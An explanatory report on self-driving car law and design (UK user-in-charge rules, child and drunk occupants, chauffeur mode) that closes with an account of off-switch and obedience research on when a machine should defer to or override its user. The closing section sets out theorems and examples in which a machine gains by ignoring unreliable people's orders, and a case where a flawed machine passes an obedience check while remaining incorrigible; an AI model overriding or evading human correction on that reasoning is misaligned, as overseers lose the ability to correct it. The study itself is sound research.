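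An operator "oversees" a journey if the licensing regulations impose requirements on it for that journey. The Act itself does not require anyone to watch the car, but the government can decide in those regulations whether the operator must have staff on call, how quickly they must answer and what they must do for a passenger who falls ill.

People who are only passengers have none of the duties of a user-in-charge. They do not need to hold a licence or be ready to drive, and a transition demand cannot make them responsible for the car.

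The Act creates a new offence of using a vehicle on a road when nobody is in a position to control it, or causing or permitting someone else to do so, unless an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone. A person has a defence if she did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them. This should protect a robotaxi passenger whose operator had lost its licence that morning.

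### The ten-year-old alone

Suppose the mother gets out at her office and sends her son on to school in the family car, which is authorised to drive itself only with a user-in-charge. The car no longer has one, so she commits the new offence by causing or permitting her son to use it, even if the software drives perfectly. In theory the boy could commit it too, because criminal responsibility begins at ten in England and Wales, but he could probably rely on the defence, since few ten-year-olds know how the government has authorised the car.

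The same trip would be lawful if the car also had an authorised no-user-in-charge feature and a licensed operator oversaw the journey, or if the boy took a licensed robotaxi. The Act sets no minimum age for passengers, so he could travel alone unless the regulations, the operator's licence or the company's terms prevented it.

It is less clear who would make sure that he wore his seat belt. As the user-in-charge, his mother had the driver's duty to do so. The robotaxi has no user-in-charge, and the parts of the Act that create the two arrangements do not pass this duty to the operator. The government could add it to the licensing regulations. Without such a rule, he would have less legal protection alone in the robotaxi than with his mother in the front seat.

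### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect in July 2021, requires each driverless vehicle to have a *technical supervisor*, a person outside the car who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it enters a minimal risk condition and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can accept or reject. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor approves it.

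German law also requires the supervisor to contact the people inside immediately when the car enters a minimal risk condition. This would matter a great deal to a ten-year-old whose car had stopped beside a busy road. In Britain, the operator is responsible for responding to the problem, but the Act does not require a person to speak to the child. The British approach gives companies more freedom to find better ways of helping passengers, though the German one makes it much easier to establish who should have helped the child if nobody did.

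### How much of this is in force

The Act became law in May 2024, but the user-in-charge rules did not take effect then. In April 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) put full implementation in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in Britain is yet a user-in-charge, so a person at the wheel of a self-driving car cannot yet claim the immunity described above.

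Part 5 of the Act, which created permits for automated passenger services, came into force early, on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will last only 12 to 18 months. For a taxi-like service, the company also needs consent from each local taxi-licensing authority whose area it may serve, according to the government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In London this authority is Transport for London (TfL).

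Until the rest of the Act applies, companies piloting driverless cars need both a permit and exemptions from older vehicle rules, including the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended, according to the government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, but not under this scheme. TfL had licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so each had a licensed driver who was legally responsible throughout the journey (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). A photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows one driver with his hands ready to intervene. Even under the new Act he would not be a user-in-charge, because a car is not travelling autonomously while someone is watching it, ready to intervene.

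At that point, no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. Waymo had hoped to open a full service there by September, but in November Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reported that Waymo still had no permit and was not expected to launch until 2027.

### Children and disabled passengers

The government's April response sets no minimum age for riding alone. Some of those it consulted had asked that companies publish a clear policy on unaccompanied children, including any age limits. They also raised the supply of child seats and the possibility of a child being left in the car. The Department for Transport said it drew on this feedback when developing guidance for the safeguarding reports that permit holders must publish. The DVSA, the government agency that runs the scheme, also includes a section on safeguarding in its application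 form, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*. Companies will therefore have to explain how they protect passengers, but they may be left to choose their own age limits.

The government has been more specific about background checks for staff. During the pilots, a safety driver who rides with passengers in a taxi-like service must hold a taxi or private hire licence, which requires an enhanced criminal record check. For remote staff, the government considers a basic check reasonable at first if the company shows how it will safeguard customers, because these staff never meet passengers in person and companies would typically record what they say. But a remote assistant may be the only adult a ten-year-old can talk to during the ride, and a basic check does not show old convictions that the law treats as spent. The government is considering whether to require more than a basic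 check.

One professional body told the consultation that taxi drivers often help to identify exploitation, and asked how a driverless service would spot a young passenger travelling under duress with an adult. Cabin cameras might help, but only if somebody is watching the footage or the software can detect signs of duress.

The main legal duty concerning disabled passengers is that ministers, before granting a permit, must consider how far the service is likely to improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. Permit holders must report on how they meet those needs, and a new panel will advise the government on accessibility. A company could meet these requirements with a car that a wheelchair user cannot board. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the vehicles on trial in London were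 not wheelchair accessible, and companies proposed to run them without a driver to help people in and out.

The committee, whose elected members scrutinise London's transport, also heard no convincing plans for passengers facing assault, coercion or a medical emergency. It wants TfL to require clear safety and accessibility plans before giving consent. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide, but by October it had not given a publication date.

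## A child or a drunk adult in the driver's seat

A British mother who sends her ten-year-old to school alone in a car that needs a user-in-charge would commit an offence, but the car might still set off. In March 2020 the American regulator NHTSA proposed a rule that would have required a dual-mode car in self-driving mode to be unable to move if its sensors detected a child in the driver's seat.

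### The child in the driver's seat

NHTSA's reasons, set out in *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), had more to do with crashes than with children grabbing the wheel. The front passenger airbag in an ordinary car must either switch off when it detects a young child or inflate in a way that is less likely to injure one seriously. The driver's airbag doesn't have to meet either requirement. Testers check that it inflates gently enough by placing a dummy the size of a small adult woman against the steering wheel. The limit on how far a crash may push the steering column back towards the seat also suits adults. The driver's seat belt, unlike the front passenger's, does not have to lock in the way that holds a child seat in place.

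None of this mattered much while every car needed an adult at the wheel. Once software can drive, a parent with a full car may put a child in the driver's seat, or the child may climb in to get the best seat.

Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and several other safety groups supported the proposal. The Center for Auto Safety wanted it to go further and require a car already on the road to come to a safe stop if a child got into the driver's seat. On a fast road, stopping could be more dangerous than driving on with the child in that seat. The Center also wanted testers to use a dummy of a ten-year-old, because the agency had proposed dummies of children aged one, three and six. A car could have passed the agency's tests and still driven off with a ten-year-old, like the one in the British example, in the driver's seat.

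The National Disability Rights Network objected that sensors could not tell a child from an adult of similar height and weight. A very short woman's own car might not drive while she sat in the driver's seat. She could move to another seat, but a rule that makes an adult leave the front of her own car because of her height is hard to defend.

General Motors, Ford and Waymo agreed that children needed protection but preferred to change the airbag rather than immobilise the car. Ford distinguished the danger of a crash from the danger that a child would accidentally take over the driving. It suggested that the car could prevent accidental takeovers by ignoring the steering wheel whenever it detected a child behind it. This would depend on the same unreliable sensors as immobilising the car, but a mistake would do much less harm. A short woman mistaken for a child would be unable to take over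 during the trip, but she would still get to work.

NHTSA dropped the requirement from the final rule of March 2022 because it knew of no production-ready sensor that could distinguish a child of six or under from an adult of the same size or smaller, and no procedure for testing one. It also did not adopt the carmakers' alternative of switching off the airbag. The steering wheel would still be in front of the child, and the agency did not know how well an infant in a rear-facing seat would survive a crash there. It also did not know how often families would use the seat for children, since safety campaigns teach them to put children in the back. The agency planned research into rules that would let the car move with a child in that seat, and expected to return to the subject.

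The agency still believed that children should not sit in the driver's seat while the software drives, but it only recommended this to parents and did not require manufacturers to enforce it. Given the sensors available in 2022, this was probably the right decision, although it leaves a child's safety to an adult who may not know that the driver's airbag is different.

The final rule offers a way around the sensor problem. If a car's controls fold away, the left front seat becomes a passenger seat while they are stowed and must have a passenger seat's airbag protection and lockable belt. A car with no driving controls has only passenger seats. A child in either car gets the better protection without the car having to detect the child's age.

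### Drunk in a parked car

Unlike a child, a drunk adult has good crash protection in the driver's seat, but the adult may be committing a crime by sitting there.

American drunk-driving laws often cover more than driving. Florida's offence applies to anyone over the limit who is "driving or in actual physical control of a vehicle", according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 316.193*. The car does not have to be moving. Florida Media Now's *Florida’s Self-Driving Cars Raise New Questions About Drunk Driving Laws* (2025) notes that Florida courts have upheld convictions of people whom police found asleep in parked cars with the keys in the ignition.

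An Alabama appeals court set out one version of the test in 1982, and a Florida court later discussed it in *State v. Barnette*, available on Counsel Stack. The prosecution had to show that the accused was in the driver's seat behind the wheel, had the ignition key within reach unless the car needed none, and was physically capable, intoxication aside, of starting the engine and making the car move.

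Alabama's courts now weigh all the circumstances to decide whether a person controls a car, according to *My Car Is My Designated Driver* (Carson, 2021), a law-review note on the state's drunk-driving statute. Control can extend even to someone behind the wheel of a broken-down car that another vehicle is towing along a public road.

The usual argument for such a broad offence is that a drunk person asleep at the wheel may wake up and drive, and police should be able to act before she does. This makes sense for an ordinary parked car, which will hurt someone only if she drives it, but less sense for a car that can take her home while she stays asleep.

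California's law is narrower because the offence is to "drive" under the influence, and the state's supreme court held in 1991 that driving requires evidence that the person deliberately moved the vehicle. *AB 2502* (2026), by staff of the Senate Committee on Public Safety, summarises how courts have applied that requirement. The movement may be slight, and the evidence can be indirect. One court accepted that a man had driven because he was alone in the driver's seat of a car parked on a freeway with its engine running, more than a mile from the nearest on-ramp. A drunk front-seat passenger who grabs the wheel and makes the car move can also be driving.

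### Three steering wheels

Imagine a woman leaves a party well over the limit, gets into her own level 4 car and tells it to take her home while she sleeps. Her legal position depends a great deal on whether the car has a steering wheel she can use.

If she is sitting behind a steering wheel that works at any time, she meets every part of Alabama's 1982 test. The software is driving, but she could take over whenever she liked.

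State laws that call the software the operator may not protect her. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) sets out one such law in the same chapter as the drunk-driving offence. That law treats an engaged ADS as the operator "unless the context otherwise requires". A prosecutor could argue that drunk driving is such a context, or that the operator's identity doesn't matter because the offence also covers physical control. Her lawyer would reply that the legislature meant the rule to apply throughout the chapter, and that she cannot control a car that something else is operating. Alabama's 2024 rule has a similar gap. It probably gives her a defence to the charge that she was driving, because Alabama's courts treat driving and operating as the same thing, but control is a separate way of committing the offence.

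In California, the prosecution would have to show that the drunk adult moved the car. The Senate committee's staff thought that a person in the driver's seat who intentionally does anything to move the vehicle is likely to count as driving. That might include tapping "start", although the state's standard jury instruction requires that she caused the car to move by exercising physical control over it. The staff thought a case would be very difficult to prove if she rode in the back seat and never touched anything that moves the vehicle.

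Sitting in the back would also take her outside Alabama's 1982 test, but it might not have helped under a bill that a Florida senator introduced in 2024. LegiScan's *FL S1172* (2024) defines actual physical control as being in or on a vehicle with the capability to operate it, whether or not anyone is operating it. A woman who could climb into the front seat arguably has that capability.

If the car locks the wheel and pedals for the whole trip, she has a much better argument, because she can't drive even if she tries. But Alabama's treatment of broken-down cars could count against her. A prosecutor may argue that if a person can be in control of a car whose engine won't run, she can be in control of one with a locked wheel. She could answer that the person in the towed car might still have been steering it, which she could not do.

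A drunk adult in a car with no wheel or pedals is in a similar position to a taxi passenger. Carson argues that Alabama's idea of control is still broad enough to include the occupant of a level 5 car, but that convicting such a person would be irrational. In Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety but legal experts warn of liability risks*, William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, says that Waymo's pull-over button gives a passenger "a certain amount of control", which could matter if the car killed someone while the passenger was drunk.

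Prosecuting a drunk passenger over a button that only requests a stop seems unlikely to succeed. Waymo bans drinking in its cars but does not ban passengers who are already drunk, according to *Can I Get a DUI in a Self-Driving Car*, a legal-information page. Still, passengers should not have to depend on a prosecutor's good sense, and a legislature could remove the doubt with a one-sentence provision.

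### When the car only assists

Courts have found it easier to decide cases involving cars that only help a person drive. In 2018 a Tesla driver passed out on the Bay Bridge in San Francisco with a blood alcohol level more than twice the legal limit. When he woke, he told an officer that he had not been driving drunk because the car was "on autopilot". A court convicted him anyway, according to material in CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026). In April 2026 Florida troopers found a woman unresponsive behind the wheel of a Tesla that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 75. Prosecutors charged her with drunk driving, according to IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI* (2026).

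A court also convicted a Chinese driver who, Notebookcheck reports, set a destination, fitted a device that made the car falsely detect a hand on the wheel, and went to sleep in the passenger seat.

These cases have little bearing on the woman going home from the party, because her level 4 car drives itself. Driver assistance still needs a competent driver, and a drunk person who relies on it leaves the car without one.

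Level 3 systems, which may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, fall in between. In 2026, California's legislature tried to define when a person using automation is driving. Under the final text of Assembly Bill 2502, a person would "drive" when using features that need supervision or may ask her to take direct control, but not when using a system that does neither. The American Automobile Association's California clubs supported an earlier version that named levels 0 to 3. They argued that a drunk person cannot safely respond to a request that may give her only seconds to take over.

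This was a sensible distinction, and it would have protected the woman in her level 4 car even if she sat behind a working wheel. Nobody in either house voted against the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27. He objected that it relied on undefined terms such as "driver support features", so police and courts would have to work out what a car's software could do before deciding whether anyone was driving. He also noted that existing law had been enough to convict the man on the Bay Bridge.

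Newsom was right about the car on the Bay Bridge, but that car needed a driver. His veto leaves Californians without a clear rule for driverless cars, and a police officer who stops one will still have to find out what its software was doing.

### Does a working wheel mean she must be sober?

One side of the dispute holds that anyone who can take the wheel must be fit to use it. However good the software is, a drunk person may wake up confused, decide that the car has missed the turning and steer into traffic. The rule is also simple to enforce, because an officer who finds a drunk person behind a working wheel does not have to find out which mode the car was in. Keeffe (2023) argues in *Designated Driver-Less Cars* that Georgia law already supports holding intoxicated drivers of autonomous vehicles liable.

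British law reaches a similar result by requiring a user-in-charge to be fit to drive. A drunk woman therefore could not lawfully take that role, even if she never expected to touch the wheel.

Others reply that drunk people are among those who most need a car that drives itself. Alabama state senator Tom Whatley told a reporter in 2017 that with such a car he could get drunk and ask Siri to take him home. Carson argues that a law meant to keep impaired drivers off the road should not discourage them from letting the car drive, and so wants Alabama to exempt the occupants of fully autonomous private cars from its drunk-driving offence. CleanTechnica's *Drunk Driving Laws Should Be Reformed For People In Autonomous Cars* (2017) reported that Australia's National Transport Commission also favoured letting drunk people use automated cars.

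The argument is strongest for a woman who has already driven to the party. If she faces the same conviction whether she drives home drunk or lets the car drive her, the law gives her no reason to choose the safer option. She could call a taxi, but so could many people who drive home drunk.

Much depends on whether drunk owners would grab the wheel more often than a ban would lead them to drive themselves. The answer hardly matters for a level 3 car, because the car may need its owner to take over, and a drunk owner will not be fit to do so. In a level 4 car, the main danger is that the owner interferes, and it makes more sense to take away her ability to interfere than to punish her for having it.

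If the car kills someone, there may be nobody to prosecute except the person inside, but that is a poor reason to convict a woman who was asleep in her own car. Widen (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, asks whether the manufacturer would be criminally liable in cases where the person inside is not.

### Chauffeur mode

A *chauffeur mode* would let the owner ride as if someone else were driving. She would select it before setting off, and the steering wheel and pedals would stay locked until the car had parked at its destination. Only a car at level 4 or above can safely offer this mode, since a level 3 car may need her to take over the driving.

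Widen and Wolf (2025), in *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, make the general case for such designs, arguing that a company building a car to carry intoxicated people should include the owner's legal safety in the specification, like her physical safety. Its lawyers and engineers would work together on features that keep her from facing a charge such as drunk-driving manslaughter. They also want Congress to protect owners, because in some situations a person can be liable merely for owning the car or being able to control it. They compare this to the Graves Amendment, a federal law that protects car rental companies when their customers cause accidents. Chauffeur mode would not be enough without the change in the law, because a lock cannot prevent liability that comes from ownership.

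The woman would also have to be unable to cancel the lock once she had set it. If she can cancel it with a tap, a prosecutor can say that she never gave up the ability to drive. Even if the controls stayed locked until the car had parked, she would then be sitting drunk behind a working wheel in her own driveway, in much the same position as the people whom Florida convicted in parked cars. The car would have to stay locked until morning, or until somebody sober unlocked it. She has a similar problem outside the party before she selects the mode. Folding the wheel away would make it more obvious to a police officer that she could not drive. Under NHTSA's rule, it would also make the seat suitable for a child, which locking the wheel in place would not.

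She gives up the chance to step in when the software is wrong. Even someone slightly over the limit might have braked for the cones that Waymo's cars drove through in November 2026. The lock would also prevent a sober husband in the passenger seat from changing places with her and driving. If the car stopped by itself in a lane of moving traffic, neither of them could move it to the shoulder.

This is probably a good trade for a badly drunk owner travelling alone, because she is more likely to cause a crash by grabbing the wheel than to prevent one. It is a worse trade when someone sober is in the car. Letting a sober person take over after the car had stopped would reduce this problem, but the car would need some way to check that he was sober, such as a breath test, and they might not have time for that.

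A robotaxi passenger accepts the same loss of control but can call the company for help, while the owner of a private car may have nobody to call. In Britain, a licensed operator would have to oversee the trip. An American chauffeur mode would need some equivalent. Without one, a drunk occupant could be locked out of the controls of a car stopped on a freeway, with no one responsible for getting her off the road.

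The lock should therefore apply only to the wheel and pedals, so that she can still open the doors, call for help and ask the car to pull over. Widen's remark about Waymo's button suggests that a manufacturer worried about its customers' criminal liability might remove the pull-over button as well, so that nobody could say the drunk owner was in control. She would then be safer from prosecution but less able to get out if she fell ill. Legislators could avoid this by stating that a request to stop is not control of the vehicle.

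## When a machine should obey an unreliable person

Even if the law treats a request to stop as harmless, the software still has to respond when a drunk passenger presses the pull-over button. She may be about to be sick, or she may think the button opens the window. A three-year-old might press it because it lights up. AI researchers have studied the more general question of when a machine built to serve someone should obey her if she is sometimes wrong.

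Two short papers from the University of California, Berkeley, supply much of the theory. Both use cars as examples, but their results come from mathematics and simulation, not records of real passengers asking to stop.

### The off-switch game

Disabling its off switch may help a machine achieve a fixed goal, because it usually can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that designers should instead build a machine to do what is best for its user but leave it uncertain about what that is. If the user reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the machine's plan is bad for her.

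In their game, the machine is considering an action, such as driving on. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the machine has only a range of estimates. Its gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over the machine's estimates and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The first term is the average result of letting her decide. The second is the best the machine can do without her.

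Theorem 1 concerns a rational person, who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. She blocks only actions that would hurt her, so the machine loses nothing by waiting for her decision, and Δ is never negative. Δ is above 0 whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even if it is very confident, although the gain is then small.

The result depends on her decisions following U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be no more useful than leaving the decision to a lightning strike. To describe people in between, the paper uses a "noisily rational" person, for whom

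π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures her unreliability. When β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and when it is huge she might as well toss a coin. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's estimates of U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine does better to wait when it is unsure and her choices respond to what is at stake, but not when it has good reason to be confident and she often overrules it by mistake.

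Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second situation with a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should clearly drive there safely, and a toddler would struggle to recognise a fault, let alone respond to it, so showing the child "a big red off switch" would be irresponsible. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. Many passengers, including ten-year-olds and drunk adults, fall somewhere between these two examples.

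### Should the car stop?

An example with invented numbers illustrates when a car should obey its passenger. A woman is riding home in a robotaxi. With probability 0.95 nothing is wrong, and continuing is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.05 she has a problem that the car cannot detect, such as an allergic reaction, and continuing is worth −60. Stopping is worth 0.

If the car ignores her, the ride is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 on average. If it obeys her and she is always right, it avoids the bad outcome and the ride is worth 9.5. Now suppose she errs with probability e in either direction, asking to stop when she is fine or failing to ask when she is in trouble. Obeying her is then worth

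0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 60 = 9.5 − 12.5e

This is better than 6.5 only when e is below 0.24, so the car should obey a passenger who is wrong one time in five and ignore one who is wrong one time in three.

The threshold allows a passenger to make several times as many mistakes as a car that always continues and still improve the outcome. The car is wrong on only 5% of rides, but each of those mistakes is a loss of 60, while a needless stop is a loss of 10.

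So far we have assumed that the car stops at a quiet kerb. If stopping does harm c because the road is fast, the value of obeying her is 9.5 − 12.5e − c(0.05 + 0.9e), and she has to be much more reliable before the car should obey her.

| Where the car would stop | Cost of stopping | Value of obeying someone who never errs | Obey if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet kerb | 0 | 9.5 | 24% |
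| Busy street | 10 | 9.0 | About 12% |
| Freeway shoulder | 30 | 8.0 | About 4% |
| Live freeway lane | 60 | 6.5 | No error rate is low enough |

Stopping in a lane of moving traffic is as bad for the passenger as continuing in the emergency, so obeying her does not help her, even if she is never wrong.

The car could instead leave the freeway and stop at the first quiet kerb. Suppose the delay harms her by 10 if she really is in trouble. Obeying late is then worth 9 − 12e, which is better than ignoring her as long as she is wrong less than about 21% of the time. The car should therefore accept most requests made on a freeway but carry them out somewhere else, which is roughly what robotaxi companies already promise.

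The car could also ask whether she meant it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that a machine designed to preserve people's power to pursue their goals will sometimes ask for confirmation, because a command may be a mistake. The best number of requests for confirmation can rise and then fall as people become more error-prone, because they also become more likely to fail to confirm a command they meant.

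The example shows the same pattern. If the woman errs 20% of the time, obeying a single press at a quiet kerb is worth 7.0. Requiring a second press raises this to about 8.0, but requiring a third lowers it slightly. These values assume that her slips are independent. A second press helps if she brushed the screen with her elbow, but does little if a toddler is pressing the button for fun. For the toddler, a conversation with support staff, like the one Zoox uses, may work better.

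### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a private car might receive thousands of instructions from the same owner and learn her preferences from them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine in that position. They write that a self-driving car should defer to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

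In the model, the person gives an order at each step and the machine decides whether to follow it. Every action has measurable features, such as speed or distance from the car ahead. The person gives each feature a weight, and an action's reward is the weighted total of its features. She knows the weights, but the machine has to infer them from her orders.

The machine's *obedience* at step n is the probability that its action, aₙ, is the one she ordered, oₙ:

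Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ)

Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that it earns, on average, compared with simply following the order:

Δₙ = E[R(aₙ) − R(oₙ)]

Here Δ measures the gain from using the machine's own judgement. This is almost the opposite of its meaning in the off-switch game, where it measured the gain from letting the person decide.

Theorem 1 says that the best possible machine averages over everything the weights might be, given her orders so far, and picks the action with the highest reward on that average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative:

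Δₙ ≥ 0 at every step

The advantage is zero at every step only if this machine behaves exactly like one that always obeys. Theorem 3 says when that happens. If π stands for the rule by which a person or machine chooses,

π(best machine) = π(obedient machine) ⇔ π(person) = π(rational person)

The best machine obeys every order if and only if the person never gives a bad one. If the person sometimes does, a machine that always obeys provides less benefit than it could.

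Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 possible actions, each described by 10 features. They drew the features and the person's weights at random and set her rationality parameter β at 2. The machine estimated her weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made her past orders most probable. It earned more than an obedient machine and eventually reached the largest advantage possible. It obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Less rational people eventually gained more from the machine's independence, but the machine took longer to learn what they wanted because their orders were poorer evidence.

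These simulations contain no roads or traffic, so they cannot show how much safer a disobedient car would be. They also suit private cars better than robotaxis. A robotaxi may carry a passenger only once and receive a single order, far too little for this kind of learning.

### When the machine is wrong about the person

The theorems assume that the machine has an accurate model of the person. Milli and colleagues thought this assumption was almost certainly false in practice, so they tested what happens when parts of the model are wrong.

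The maximum-likelihood machine chooses the same action even if it is wrong about her reliability, β, because the error scales all its estimates of her weights by the same factor. But the theoretically best machine may act differently if it has the wrong β.

The maximum-likelihood machine is also at least as likely to follow a person's first order as any other machine that learns in this way. It refuses only if no set of weights would make the order the best choice. The paper presents this as giving people the benefit of the doubt, but it causes a problem in the example of the child. The model lets a person put any weight on any feature, including a high positive weight on danger. If switching to manual is the most dangerous option, it is the best choice for someone who loves danger, so the machine would give the child control the first time she pressed the button. To prevent this, designers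 would have to rule out such preferences in advance.

Leaving out something the person cares about is a more serious error than including something irrelevant. If a car's model includes speed, comfort and journey time but not ice, its owner's orders to slow down on a frozen road will look like mistakes, and the car will become less obedient just when it should listen to her. In the simulations, machines with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed.

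The paper therefore suggests a trial period. The machine obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the person's first. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped machines whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

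Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the check can fail. Suppose a car's software records "stop at the kerb" and "stop in the lane" as the same action, and always performs the worse one, stopping in the lane. Its predictions of the passenger's orders will look perfect, so it will pass the check and keep stopping there.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually build machines that decide intelligently when to obey, but that today's imperfect machines should "err on the side of obedience". Waymo's failures at freeway roadworks support this advice, because the fault would have been worse if the cars had discounted orders from passengers who could see the cones.

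### False alarms and missed emergencies

The worked example assumes that the woman is as likely to raise a false alarm as to miss a real emergency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case.

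If f is the woman's rate of false alarms and m is her rate of missed emergencies, obeying her at a quiet kerb is worth 9.5(1 − f) − 3m. (This formula follows the paper's proof, because the one displayed in the main theorem has an error in the last term.) Obeying beats ignoring her when 9.5f + 3m is less than 3. If she never raises a false alarm, the car should obey her even if she sleeps through most emergencies. Even if she never misses an emergency, it should obey her only while her false alarm rate is below about 32%. A press must be good evidence of trouble, which in this example means she must be more than about three times as likely to press when something is wrong as when nothing is.

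Counting missed problems separately from needless button presses describes real passengers better than a single error rate does. A drunk adult who dozes for most of the trip may miss problems but rarely press the button for no reason, so a press from him is strong evidence that something is wrong. A bored toddler may press it so often that her presses mean very little.

Wängberg and colleagues represent mistakes by treating the person as sometimes trying to get the worst result. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive. With only two options, this assumption doesn't change the arithmetic, because anyone who doesn't pick the better option has picked the worse one. But it doesn't explain why people err, so it gives no reason to expect fewer errors when more is at stake.

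In the off-switch game, a noisily rational person errs less when more is at stake. With β set at 10, she would ask to stop on about 27% of the rides where nothing is wrong but would almost never miss an emergency. Obeying her is worth about 6.9, slightly better than ignoring her. Obeying a passenger who erred 27% of the time in both directions would be worth only about 6.1. Sober adults are probably more like the first passenger. A toddler's mistakes don't become rarer when the danger grows, so a car should not treat her as an adult with a larger β.

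### Does the car need to know who is asking?

All these formulas require an estimate of the passenger's competence. A company may have the account holder's date of birth and a camera in the cabin, but it cannot learn from either how often this passenger presses buttons for no reason. For a passenger with dementia, that frequency may change during the ride.

The company could avoid the problem by setting one rule for everybody. Suppose nine riders in ten err 5% of the time and the tenth errs half the time. Obeying all of them at a quiet kerb has an average value of about 8.3. A perfect detector that let the car ignore only the unreliable riders would raise this slightly, to about 8.6, but a car with a real detector would sometimes ignore a reliable adult in an emergency. The car should usually stop for anyone when stopping has little downside.

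For the unreliable riders, obeying is worth 3.25 and ignoring is worth 6.5, a difference the average does not show. A child who keeps stopping the car may be late for school or end up alone on an unfamiliar street. The car could reduce that harm by keeping the doors shut until an adult had spoken to her, but it would be wrong to do this to an adult who wanted to get out. On a freeway shoulder, even the reliable riders' 5% error rate is above the limit in the table, so the car should drive on to a safer place no matter who pressed the button.

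In these models, obedience has value only if it leads to a better result. But an adult may want to get out and walk for a reason the company thinks foolish, and it would be odd to count this as an error. In principle, the off-switch game doesn't count it as one, because the person's own preferences determine what is good for her. A company applying the theory would have to estimate those preferences, and it might be tempted to classify inconvenient requests as mistakes, because every stop takes a car out of service for a few minutes.

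### What the car and the passenger each know

Later papers have questioned the assumption that a rational person knows enough to judge the machine's plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine with information a person lacks may do better by not waiting for her decision, even if she reasons perfectly.

In one example, a woman wants software to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the software knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. If the software always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if it asks only about code for the new version, which could crash the computer, and immediately runs code for the old version, which does little harm on the wrong system. Under both policies, she says yes only if she has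 the new version. When the software asks only about code for the new version, she therefore approves only code that suits her computer.

The woman in the robotaxi knows that her throat is swelling, and the car's sensors have detected a motorcyclist beside it. If either had all the other's information, it would be safe to leave the decision to that side alone. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide. The car cannot usefully show her all its sensor data, but she can tell it that she can't breathe, so cars should make it easy for passengers to say why they want to stop. However, in some of their games, when the person has more information, or the machine can send her more, the machine's best strategy is to defer to her less often.

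A button gives the car very little of this information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same action is best for two different goals, a machine that sees a person take that action can't be sure which goal she has, even if she is perfectly rational. A passenger who wants coffee and a passenger who can't breathe will both ask the car to pull over. From the request alone, the car can determine that the passenger wants to stop, but not how much risk to take to stop quickly.

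The car may also misunderstand her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine might hear "no" when the person said "yes", so that waiting for her answer is no longer worthwhile. In the worked example, suppose the woman is right nine times in ten but a voice system reverses one answer in five. The car then acts on the wrong answer 26% of the time, above the 24% threshold. Under the theory, it should ignore a fairly reliable woman because it hears poorly. A better response is to give her a physical button.

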